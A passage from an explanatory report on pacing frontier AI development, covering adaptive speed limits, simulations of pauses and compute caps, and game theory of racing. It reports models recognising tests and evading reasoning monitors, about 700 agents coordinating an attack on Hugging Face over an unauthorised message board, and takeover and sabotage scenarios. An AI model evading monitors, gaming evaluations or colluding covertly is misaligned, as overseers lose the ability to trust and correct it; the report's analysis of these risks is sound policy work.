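| Time, for certain | None | 0.80 |

The more that time alone can teach, the slower the best start. The danger is the same in every row.

### Adaptive speed limits

Companies may not choose the scale that is best for society. Suppose a company receives all of the gain but bears only a third of the harm, so it loses 1 instead of 3 when the technology is bad. In the third row of the table, it would launch at full scale immediately, and society would get 0.40 instead of 0.53.

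An adaptive speed limit caps how far a company can scale a technology in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as information arrives. To set the cap, the regulator works out what it would do if it controlled the technology, using only what it knows. For example, it could cap the scale at one third for the first year, then lift the cap in the second year if no harm had come to light, or hold the technology where it was if harm had.

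Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about such limits. The first concerns a regulator who doesn't know what the company has learned or how much of the harm it ignores. No other rule, including any tax, gives society a better worst-case result than a cap. If the company knows no more than the regulator, no rule can beat the regulator's own best plan. The cap guarantees a result at least that good. A company that stays below the cap must have seen some reason for caution, and because it cares less about harm than society does, society gains from its caution too.

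According to the second theorem, of all the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. This matters because governments can rarely bind their successors. If a future regulator might want to replace the rule, a company might behave strategically now in the hope of changing it. The proof requires the technology to have a finite number of possible levels.

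Both results assume that there is a single company, that it is at least as eager as society and knows at least as much as the regulator, and that the regulator can observe the scale and fully enforce the cap. The guarantee would fail if there were a foreign rival or a secret training run. It also covers only the worst case. If the company in the example knew for certain that its technology was good, society would lose two thirds of a year's gain under the cap, and the regulator could not simply trust the company's assurance.

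The theorems don't establish how tight a limit on AI should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that question, and who should decide it, to democratic debate. They show that their results still hold if waiting can make a technology safer as well as better understood, for example because researchers develop safeguards or parliaments pass laws.

### If people learn only from time, or only from use

Earlier economic models allowed for only one kind of learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns only as time passes. In their main example, a new technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after twenty years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology could not then switch back. By their formula, each year without a disaster lowers the 20% probability, to about 8% after twenty years and 3% after forty.

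In this model, the best plan is for the least dangerous sectors to adopt the technology first and the others to follow, slowly at the start and faster later. Full adoption takes about forty years if the technology would raise economic growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost sixty if it would raise growth to 3.8%. A more productive technology should spread more slowly because more capable technology also does more damage in the model, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far ahead. This result holds only where the possible damage exceeds what the technology produces. Where the damage is smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

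Companies that bear only part of the damage from AI adopt it too early, and sometimes in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI that spreads disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. They suggest keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe over time.

The figures of forty and sixty years can't be taken as estimates for real AI. The example discounts the future by 4% a year, and the model breaks down if growth reaches that rate, because the future then becomes infinitely valuable. Many people expect AI to raise growth well above 4%.

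Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that regulators learn from real use. Faster adoption then exposes harms sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can withdraw the technology afterwards. Society can even be right to adopt a technology that looks harmful on average. With the payoffs from the two-year example and a 30% chance that the technology is bad, a full launch loses 0.2 on average in the first year. But society learns whether the technology is bad, and if it can withdraw a bad one, it gains 0.7 on average in the second year.

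If adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes optimists more cautious and some pessimists bolder. In the example, an optimist starts at two thirds of full scale instead of launching fully. With a 26% chance of harm, someone who could learn nothing would refuse the technology, but someone who learns by doing should start at nearly half scale.

The right assumption depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a model will help somebody write malicious software, but it can't easily test how growing up with AI will affect a generation of pupils because, as Gans points out, people change their behaviour in response. Learning from use suits the harms that mainly concern Gans, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, because people can still respond after most of them occur.

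Both papers are about how widely people use AI, not how capable the best models become. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology keeps improving at the same rate however few sectors adopt it. A government that agreed with Gans could encourage hospitals and schools to use existing models and still limit the training of stronger ones. People would keep learning from using the existing models while those limits were in place.

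### What extra time is for

Amodei's case for slowing down in 2026 depends on what developers can learn from current models. In his September essay, he says that the question about a pause was always what developers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls current models a gold mine of insight, and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

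People could always use the same reasoning to justify building one more generation of models. In 2023 it was a reason to wait for models that could act as agents. In 2026 someone could argue that today's agents reveal little about superintelligence, so developers should build something closer to it first. Each step would look sensible until developers built a model whose first serious failure was irreversible.

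To avoid this, a developer needs a rule for when to stop, preferably one chosen in advance. Amodei's essay implies that developers should slow down once models show the kinds of failure that researchers need to study. Models now do, so his argument is not simply an excuse to continue. But he made this argument after the failures had occurred, and it doesn't address the claim that the next model will fail in new and more instructive ways.

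The two-year example suggests a better test. Developers should compare what they could learn from a year of studying their current models with what they could learn from a stronger model, and allow for the damage the stronger model might do. While current models still behave in ways nobody can explain, developers would probably learn a lot from a year of studying them, which favours a slower start.

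Amodei probably also underrates what a pause in 2023 could have achieved. His own history of interpretability shows that weak models were useful for developing methods. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found parts of image-recognition models that responded to wheels, and traced how other parts used them to recognise cars. Researchers later developed a method for language models and used it to find more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model much weaker than today's. They could have used a pause to improve the tools they now need to detect deception, even though deception may be hard to study in a model that can't deceive.

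Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models had caused no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They revised their paper in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The absence of harm is also weak evidence about whether continuing without a pause was wise, since a technology with a 20% chance of being bad turns out well four times in five.

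False alarms are possible too. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) recalls that the people behind Anthropic were worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that now seems quaint. The post adds that a pause would suit a company with billions of dollars coming in. That motive deserves suspicion, but it doesn't affect whether there is now more to study.

Others accept that time is valuable but deny that a year or two is enough. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

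Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing the car from 90 to 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calls 50 too generous and changes it to 85, because Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on stronger ones. The comparison is fair if developers can see nothing ahead, but if they can see a little, it would be safe to drive slowly enough to brake in time. Much therefore depends on how well researchers can detect danger in a model before it does harm.

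### Whether understanding is keeping up

Researchers have made progress in understanding how models work inside. In 2025, Amodei described most neurons, the small units that make up a network, as a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this standard view is mostly wrong. He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

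This is encouraging, because models may be easier to read than researchers had thought. It also shows how young the field is, since researchers were still revising their understanding of the basic units while companies were selling models built from them. Even knowing what each neuron does doesn't let researchers predict what billions of connections will do together. Amodei thought in 2025 that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million that Anthropic had found were at most about 3% of them.

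Researchers also use simulated workplaces and other tests to learn how a model behaves, but these work less well if the model can tell it is being tested. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports more signs of this awareness than in the previous model. In some tests, Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Greater capability directly reduces researchers' understanding here, because the skills that make a model useful also help it recognise an artificial situation.

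Poor tests weaken the case for waiting as well as the case for launching. In the two-year example, doing nothing for a year is better than a full launch only if the harm has more than a one-in-three chance of coming to light in that year. That chance may be lower if a bad model behaves well whenever people test it. The decision then depends on how dangerous people thought the technology was to begin with. A full launch would be worthwhile on average at a 20% chance of harm, but above 25% it would be better never to launch.

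The attack on Hugging Face shows how little a company can know about what its own models are doing. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models with access to a shared board for months and discovered this only after the attack.

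The investigators needed six days at OpenAI to describe how the agents had behaved, so people can learn a lot quickly from a failure that leaves records and does little damage. But the evidence was already there during the months of training before the attack, and nobody learned from it. The agents were taking part in a security test when they attacked, so even learning in a laboratory put outsiders at risk.

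### Using stronger models to understand more

Greater capability can also increase understanding. Anthropic used an AI model to label the millions of concepts it found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a task far too large for people. The clearest recent example is in ordinary software. Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. One proof shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

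Such proofs used to take experts years; the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took twenty person-years. A simple program can check each step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. This is a strong argument for dependence, since weaker models could not have done the work, and the proofs give defenders knowledge they can use immediately.

However, a proof covers only the property that someone has written down. "This program never reads memory it shouldn't" is a precise statement about software. Nobody has yet written an equally precise statement that a model will act on human intentions, so even a stronger model could not yet prove it.

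In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, when solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians value a proof partly for its ideas, which they can use elsewhere. If a model produces the proof and nobody learns the ideas, the number of solved problems can rise much faster than human understanding.

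Understanding a proof hardly matters for the security of a software library, because a program that can't crash is safe to use even if nobody has read the proof. Understanding matters more in AI safety research, where people often don't know in advance which property they need. Claude agents outscored human researchers on the problem of supervising a stronger model, but the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Somebody still had to find out why the method worked in one setting and not in the other.

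## Simulations of pauses and speed limits

Researchers simulate the development of AI because they can't rerun it to find out whether a pause would have helped. They write equations for how fast AI improves and how dangerous it becomes, put numbers into them, and compare the results under different rules. In a calibrated simulation, they choose the numbers so that the results match something people already know or believe. Weather forecasters calibrate their models to measured temperatures and winds, but simulations of AI pacing rely largely on the AI Futures Project's judgments about the future. Researchers can use these simulations to work out what would follow if those judgments were right, but not to test the judgments.

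### The scenario

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built such a simulation for *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. It covers the "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan takes these judgments from the AI Futures Project:

- At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI.
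- If independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%.
- Three companies are at the frontier.
- They can fall about a year behind schedule before a foreign rival overtakes them.

Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a company normally uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Two further assumptions are that halving the compute for capability research slows that research by about 30%, and that the danger rises so steeply that three quarters of it comes in the last three months.

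### The rules

Most of the rules come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, who call their proposals tentative:

- **Full pause.** The company stops improving its models and uses all its compute to serve customers.
- **Pause with safety research.** The company moves the compute for capability research to safety research. Gan added this version because Amodei wants developers to spend the extra time on safety.
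- **Minimum compute shares.** At least 70% of compute goes to customers, for example, and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research.
- **Lag.** The company may use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. A waiting period is a short lag.
- **Risk ceiling.** Independent assessors check that no company causes more than, say, a 1% existential risk per month.

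### Keeping a ceiling and a deadline

A regulator might want to promise both that the monthly risk will never exceed a ceiling and that no capability will arrive more than a year late. Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard rate of 4.9% a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6% each, and works out what the two promises require:

1. Without any safety research, operating the last model of the takeoff period would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. At that rate, a catastrophe would happen within eleven days on average.
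2. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
3. If a company used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so it would need about 17 months.
4. The company has 30 months, made up of the normal 18 and the 12 that the deadline allows.

The 17 months of safety research would fit into the 30 available, but a company that used all its compute for safety would never build the stronger models. Gan's solution is for the company to do only safety research for 12 months and then follow its original schedule a year late. By the end of those 12 months, its compute has quadrupled, so capability research that would have taken half its compute a year earlier takes only one eighth. The other seven eighths go to safety research for the remaining 18 months.

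If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, this plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 2%. If safety research is only 69% as productive, the plan still keeps both promises, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Full speed would also be more dangerous in that case, so the plan would reduce the risk by more than the difference between 75% and 8%. At half the assumed productivity, the risk at full speed would be 93.5%.

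Customers would get nothing for 30 months. They would lose all of AI's value to them in the first two years, but only 13% of its value over five years. The five-year share is smaller because AI becomes so much more useful later that the first two years account for just 7% of the total. The 13% doesn't take into account that a catastrophe would also end the services. Gan assumes that the company's compute keeps doubling every six months even without revenue from customers, so governments or very patient investors would have to pay for it. If the takeoff period normally lasted 36 months instead of 18, customers would lose 43% of the five-year value under the plan.

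### The productivity of safety research

This plan depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan uses 8.3% for a company that gives safety its usual 5% of compute, but nobody has measured this. Gan derived the figure from the judgment that the project's regime of independent assessors would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. He treated the regime as a twelve-month pause at the start and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to have that effect. A different reading of the same judgment would give a different figure.

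| Productivity, compared with Gan's assumption | Minimum time for the safety research | Can a regulator promise both the ceiling and the deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 months | Yes, for 4.1% of five-year services |
| 69% | 25 months | Yes, for 13% |
| 57% | 30 months | Unknown |
| 50% | 34 months | No |
| 25% | 69 months | No |

At 50%, no rule would allow both promises to be kept, because the research would take longer than the 30 months available. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can neither find a plan that works nor rule one out. The regulator has to choose the rules before knowing which row of the table applies.

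The plan also works only if early safety research protects people from later models. If half of the knowledge from that research became useless by the end of the takeoff period, the plan would fail even with research as productive as assumed. The mixed results of the Claude agents' safety research make this a realistic worry.

Gan gets the same thresholds when the risk at full speed is 25%, 10% or 5%, because the ceiling in the simulation falls in proportion to the danger. If the risk at full speed were 10% and the regulator instead kept the ceiling at 4.9% a month, the last model would be only about four times over it, and six months of safety research could be enough.

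### How the rules compare

Gan also adjusts each rule to delay AI by at most a year and calculates how much it lowers the 75% risk. The table gives the fall in percentage points, so a negative number means the rule makes a catastrophe more likely.

| Rule | Assumed productivity | A quarter as productive | Productivity triples as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 12.3 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
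| Pause with safety research | 54.8 | 20.8 | 55.3 |
| Minimum compute shares | 58.6 | 15.3 | 63.2 |
| Lag on research models | 6.8 | −12.1 | 18.9 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | −24.5 | 65.0 |

A year's delay helps far more if the company spends it on safety research. The pause with safety research and the minimum shares both move compute to safety early and lower the risk in every column.

The lag and the ceiling slow development mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous, so people live with those models for longer and state risk increases. The extra months do more harm than good if safety research is weak, but they are worthwhile if stronger models make that research much more productive.

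The ceiling does badly in the first column because Gan's simulated company develops at full speed until it reaches the ceiling and only then slows down, which leaves a 64.5% risk of catastrophe. The plan of learning first stays under the same ceiling, takes the same extra year and leaves a 2% risk. A monthly ceiling therefore guarantees very little by itself. At 4.9% a month for 30 months, the total risk could reach 77%, slightly more than at full speed. A regulator who adopts a monthly ceiling should also limit the total risk.

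The simulation may understate the value of the lag because it leaves out one benefit. Lifland and colleagues point out that the lag would also delay the time when models could sabotage AI research or train their successors to share their goals.

Bostrom and Gan also disagree about when to pause. Bostrom advised hurrying at first and pausing once a superintelligent system exists. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the very start, followed by the original schedule, cuts the risk to 15%, and no later start does better. Starting later helps noticeably only if safety research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, waiting until the tenth month leaves a risk of 27% instead of 30%. They disagree because Bostrom's main calculations count the danger of launching a superintelligence, which developers can study before launch, while Gan's models are dangerous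 as soon as a company uses them. A pause that begins in the last month or so of Gan's scenario adds more danger than it removes.

### Overhang

An overhang is unused capacity that builds up during a pause and allows faster progress once the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, a company that pauses for a year comes back to four times as much compute, which it can use in two ways.

If the company puts half of its compute into capability research again after the pause, it works twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause. It finishes in about 11 months instead of 18, so a twelve-month pause delays the end of the takeoff period by only five months. If a regulator instead holds capability research to one eighth of compute, with the same growth in compute, the full twelve-month delay remains and three eighths of the company's compute becomes available for safety research or customers.

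AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* similarly argues that restrictions on training compute in general lead to rapid progress later only if governments suddenly lift them or companies evade them, and if progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been. Relaxing a limit gradually avoids the sudden jump.

A pause can lower the risk even if progress is faster afterwards. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieved nothing. The company would spend the extra year with a fairly harmless model and then pass through the dangerous stages more quickly. This result assumes that hurrying doesn't make each advance more dangerous. Even under that assumption, a pause that began after about the thirteenth month would raise the risk, because the company would be waiting with a dangerous model.

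### What a waiting period would achieve

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. In December, Lifland estimated its effect with the AI Futures Project's simulation, which gave wide ranges. In the median estimates, the proposed period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day period that Anthropic is trying out would delay them by a median of about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout the takeoff period.

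The delay is shorter than the total waiting time, because researchers keep working with the older model while they wait. Häggström supposes for the sake of argument that it will take six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level. Six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks, about three times Lifland's longer estimate.

The estimate for the longer period is also generous, because it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

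Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model, the stage when a model learns from a huge body of data. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the company has moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay happens once, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model. Research and development also continue during the delay, and the company can use any better methods it finds when training starts, so the new model arrives later but is better than it would have been.

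Gan's scenario allows a rough estimate of how much such delays reduce risk. If a company paused for two months at the start of the takeoff period, with safety research at its usual share and no growth in compute, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 69%. A two-week pause would lower it to between 73% and 74%. A waiting period would probably reduce the risk less, because much of its delay comes later, when models are more dangerous.

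### Caps on compute or limits on risk

Some of Lifland's colleagues prefer to limit compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on the share of its compute that each company uses to make its models more capable. Their example is a company that uses 64% for this purpose and 19% to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", the rapid progress they expect once AI improves itself. Gan's formula gives a similar delay, with a cut from 64% to 15% stretching an 18-month takeoff to about 27 months. This only weakly confirms their estimate, because the 18-month figure also comes from the AI Futures Project.

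To enforce the cap, companies would log everything their chips do, sort the work into categories and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Work that improves both safety and capability would count as capability work, so companies couldn't avoid the cap by relabelling it. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to set up a more lasting policy.

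Amodei would rather block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland disagrees about which approach is more promising. Gan's simulation shows the tradeoff between them. A fixed limit on compute makes the length of the delay predictable, but the remaining risk depends on how productive safety research is. A limit on risk keeps the risk down, but the delay could last for years.

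A limit on risk also works only if somebody can measure the risk. Lifland thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable given the current science, although he agrees that governments should have the power to block a model. Some models can tell when people are testing them, which supports his doubts. But the dispute is partly about timing, since in August Lifland and colleagues called a limit on risk their best guess at the ideal system and said it would need more preparation. They also warned that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it more easily, because risk assessments are subjective.

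In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Romeo Dean rate caps as about equal to lags or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows development immediately and a lag does more in the long run.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) concludes that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of a model's time horizon, the length of the software tasks it can finish. If that length had been doubling every six months, it would then double every twelve. The paper assumes that models can't set off runaway progress through better software alone. If they can, a cap on compute would delay AI progress by less than the paper's result implies.

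### Who gives up the compute

More compute for safety research has to come from either customers or capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares how much taking compute from each would reduce risk for the same loss of services.

Taking compute from customers doesn't delay AI, but it means they get less from each model. In the simulation, they give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, it would fall to 14%. Allowing the regulator to slow capability research as well would lower the 51% risk by less than one percentage point for the same loss of services. Someone who opposes any slowdown could support this policy, because it steers AI development without restraining it. But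 it leaves a much higher risk than the plan that delays AI by a year.

The company should spend relatively more on safety early in the takeoff period. Safety knowledge gained early protects people from more of the later models, and customers lose less at that stage because the models are less useful.

Capability research becomes the better source of compute if customers gain little from the end of the takeoff period. But they could lose a lot from a delay, because once capability research is no longer needed, its half of the compute could go to them, raising their share from 45% to 95%. Their share might rise by less if chips built for training don't suit them. Gan calculates that customers are the better source if their share afterwards is above 63.5%, and that otherwise it is better to slow capability research.

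The answer also changes if companies already use most of their compute for research, because cutting capability research then causes less delay per unit of compute freed. Taking compute from customers is no longer the better option once capability research uses more than 64% of the total, even if customers could use all the compute it frees afterwards. In one frontier company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that, on those figures, the compute for extra safety research should come from capability research, which would delay the arrival of AI.

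## Game theory of racing and agreement

A company or government that considers slowing down has to ask what its rivals would do. Game theory studies choices like this, where the result also depends on what others choose.

### The argument for racing

The commonest objection to restraint is that if we slow down, a less careful rival wins. Companies make it about one another, and governments about foreign countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the version about countries before they criticise it. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that at least matches the most competent people in every cognitive field. The argument runs roughly as follows:

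1. Companies can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security therefore depends on who gets there first.
4. A rival is already racing or soon will be.
5. The country should therefore develop AI as fast as it can and try to slow its rivals.

The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, a supporter of racing: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

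The argument assumes that whoever finishes first gains a lasting advantage. If coming second is nearly as good, a delay of a few months does little harm. It also assumes that the rival would build more dangerous AI or use it worse. That has to remain true after both sides have hurried, and a careful company that drops its precautions to stay ahead may end up no safer than the rival it fears. Finally, it assumes that slowing down would use up the whole lead. A country that is six months ahead can spend three months on safety and still be first.

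### How long a lead lasts

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes a lead of four to eight months over a foreign follower and uses six months in the main calculations. The estimate is the AI Futures Project's judgment about a generic leader and follower, not a measurement of the gap between the United States and China. In 2025, Amodei hoped that export controls would provide a much longer lead of one or two years.

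In Gan's model, a leader that stopped completely would stay ahead for twelve months, because the follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn, and the follower has to rely on its own research. If everything else moves at a constant speed, the time it takes to catch up is:

ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is the speed of this learning divided by the speed of the follower's own research, both measured when the leader stops. With δ at 13% and u at 3.9, the follower needs about twelve months to close the gap.

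Gan chose these values to fit the AI Futures Project's judgment that catching up would take about a year, so they are not measurements either. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six months, and one that also had as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months.

A government that wants more room to slow down can try to lengthen the lead. In the model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Better protection of trade secrets would slow the follower's learning, and chip export controls would slow its research. Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost.

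The leader also has to slow down at the right time. If the leader keeps to the monthly risk ceiling from Gan's earlier simulation while the follower keeps racing, the combined chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows when models are most dangerous and the follower catches up.

China's attitude to pacing matters as much as how far behind it is. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, President Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" risks from AI in a recent speech, though outsiders find this hard to interpret. The remark is some evidence that China's leaders see at least some danger, but it doesn't commit China to slowing down or answer the American calls for pacing.

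### A worked example

Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. In this example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first and 60% if the rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%.

To compare these outcomes, suppose that you value a world order led by your country at 1, a shared order at 0.75, an order led by the rival at 0.5 and extinction at 0. These values are invented. The average results for you are:

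- only you rush: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- only the rival rushes: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2
- neither rushes: 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675

If the rival is going to rush, you do better by rushing too. Winning the race is worth 0.5 and losing it is worth 0.2, so an equal chance of winning is worth 0.35, while waiting is worth only 0.2. If the rival is going to wait, you do better by waiting as well, because that is worth 0.675 and rushing is worth 0.5.

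| | The rival waits | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.35 (0.5 if you are sure to win) |

The example is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. If the rival's values mirror yours, the game has two equilibria. Either both sides wait or both rush, and in each case neither side gains by changing its choice alone. People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both waited.

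Which equilibrium the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With the figures in the table, a country should wait if it thinks its rival is more than about 46% likely to wait. Carlsmith warns that these predictions can be self-fulfilling, because a country that announces that its rival will surely race gives that rival a reason to race.

Fear of the rival makes cooperation harder, but it doesn't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If you think an order led by the rival would be as bad as extinction, you need to be about 59% sure that the rival will wait, instead of 46%, for waiting to be your better choice. But if the rival does wait, waiting is still better for you, because the rival can't win a race it hasn't entered.

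### What would make it a prisoner's dilemma

Fairly small changes to the example would make rushing the better choice even against a rival who waits.

| Change | You alone rush | Both wait | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.35 |
| Your rushing carries a 30% risk | 0.7 | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Waiting still leaves a 40% risk | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| A shared order is worth only 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

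In the last three rows, both countries would like an agreement and both would be tempted to break it. The game changes when the risk from a country's own rushing falls below 32.5%, when the risk that remains after waiting rises above 33%, or when a shared order is worth less than 0.56. People who agree that AI is dangerous can therefore disagree about which game the countries are in, because they disagree about how much waiting would reduce the risk.

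Other changes make cooperation easier. If both countries rush, both may build a superintelligence, and either one might kill everybody. If the two failures are independent, the chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Even if the survivors live under an order worth 0.75, rushing is worth 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 from letting the rival go ahead, so waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does.

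A rival that sees no danger gains nothing from an agreement, because it values an even race at 0.75, the same as mutual waiting, and rushing alone at 1. Persuading it that the danger is real therefore has to come before any negotiation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models two countries. The countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still race, but cooperation is more stable.

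*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a formula for the point at which the game changes. Counting a world where nobody builds superintelligence as zero, it is a stag hunt when the chance of doom is above:

value of winning ÷ (value of winning + badness of doom)

The threshold probability of doom is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad. A reader objected that leaders who hope AI will let them live almost forever might value winning enormously, which would raise the threshold.

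The preferences AI executives express sound more like those of players in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so". Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Executives lose nothing by making such statements, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do.

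### The best case for racing and the reply

The best case for racing adds three arguments to the basic one. People would get AI's benefits sooner, safety researchers would have stronger models to study and to use in their research, and once AI improves itself, even a small lead could become decisive. If all this is right, a country that slows down gives up a great deal and gains little safety.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is against a country's own interests even if AGI would give the winner a decisive advantage. They list several ways in which a race could lead to at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

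- AI that nobody can control takes over.
- The people who control AGI use it to dominate everyone else.
- A country attacks its rival to stop it from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes break one part of society after another until the whole collapses.
- People hand over power to AI gradually, under competitive pressure.

Because these dangers rest on different assumptions, someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 23%.

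The danger of war is a particular problem for supporters of racing because it follows from their own premise. If a country believes that losing the race means permanent domination, it has reason to strike before it loses. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also make this point and call the situation a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning would bring complete domination. They concede that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence its opponent's choice through deterrence and cooperation. The worked example partly supports them, since a country needs only about even odds that its rival will wait to justify waiting itself, but the example doesn't establish what those odds are.

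In 2025 they also denied that a race to AGI had begun, although the US AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. By their definition, a country is racing only if it puts speed ahead of nearly everything else. The plan also gives priority to evaluations, so its title alone isn't enough to establish whether the US is racing.

### More rivals and more information

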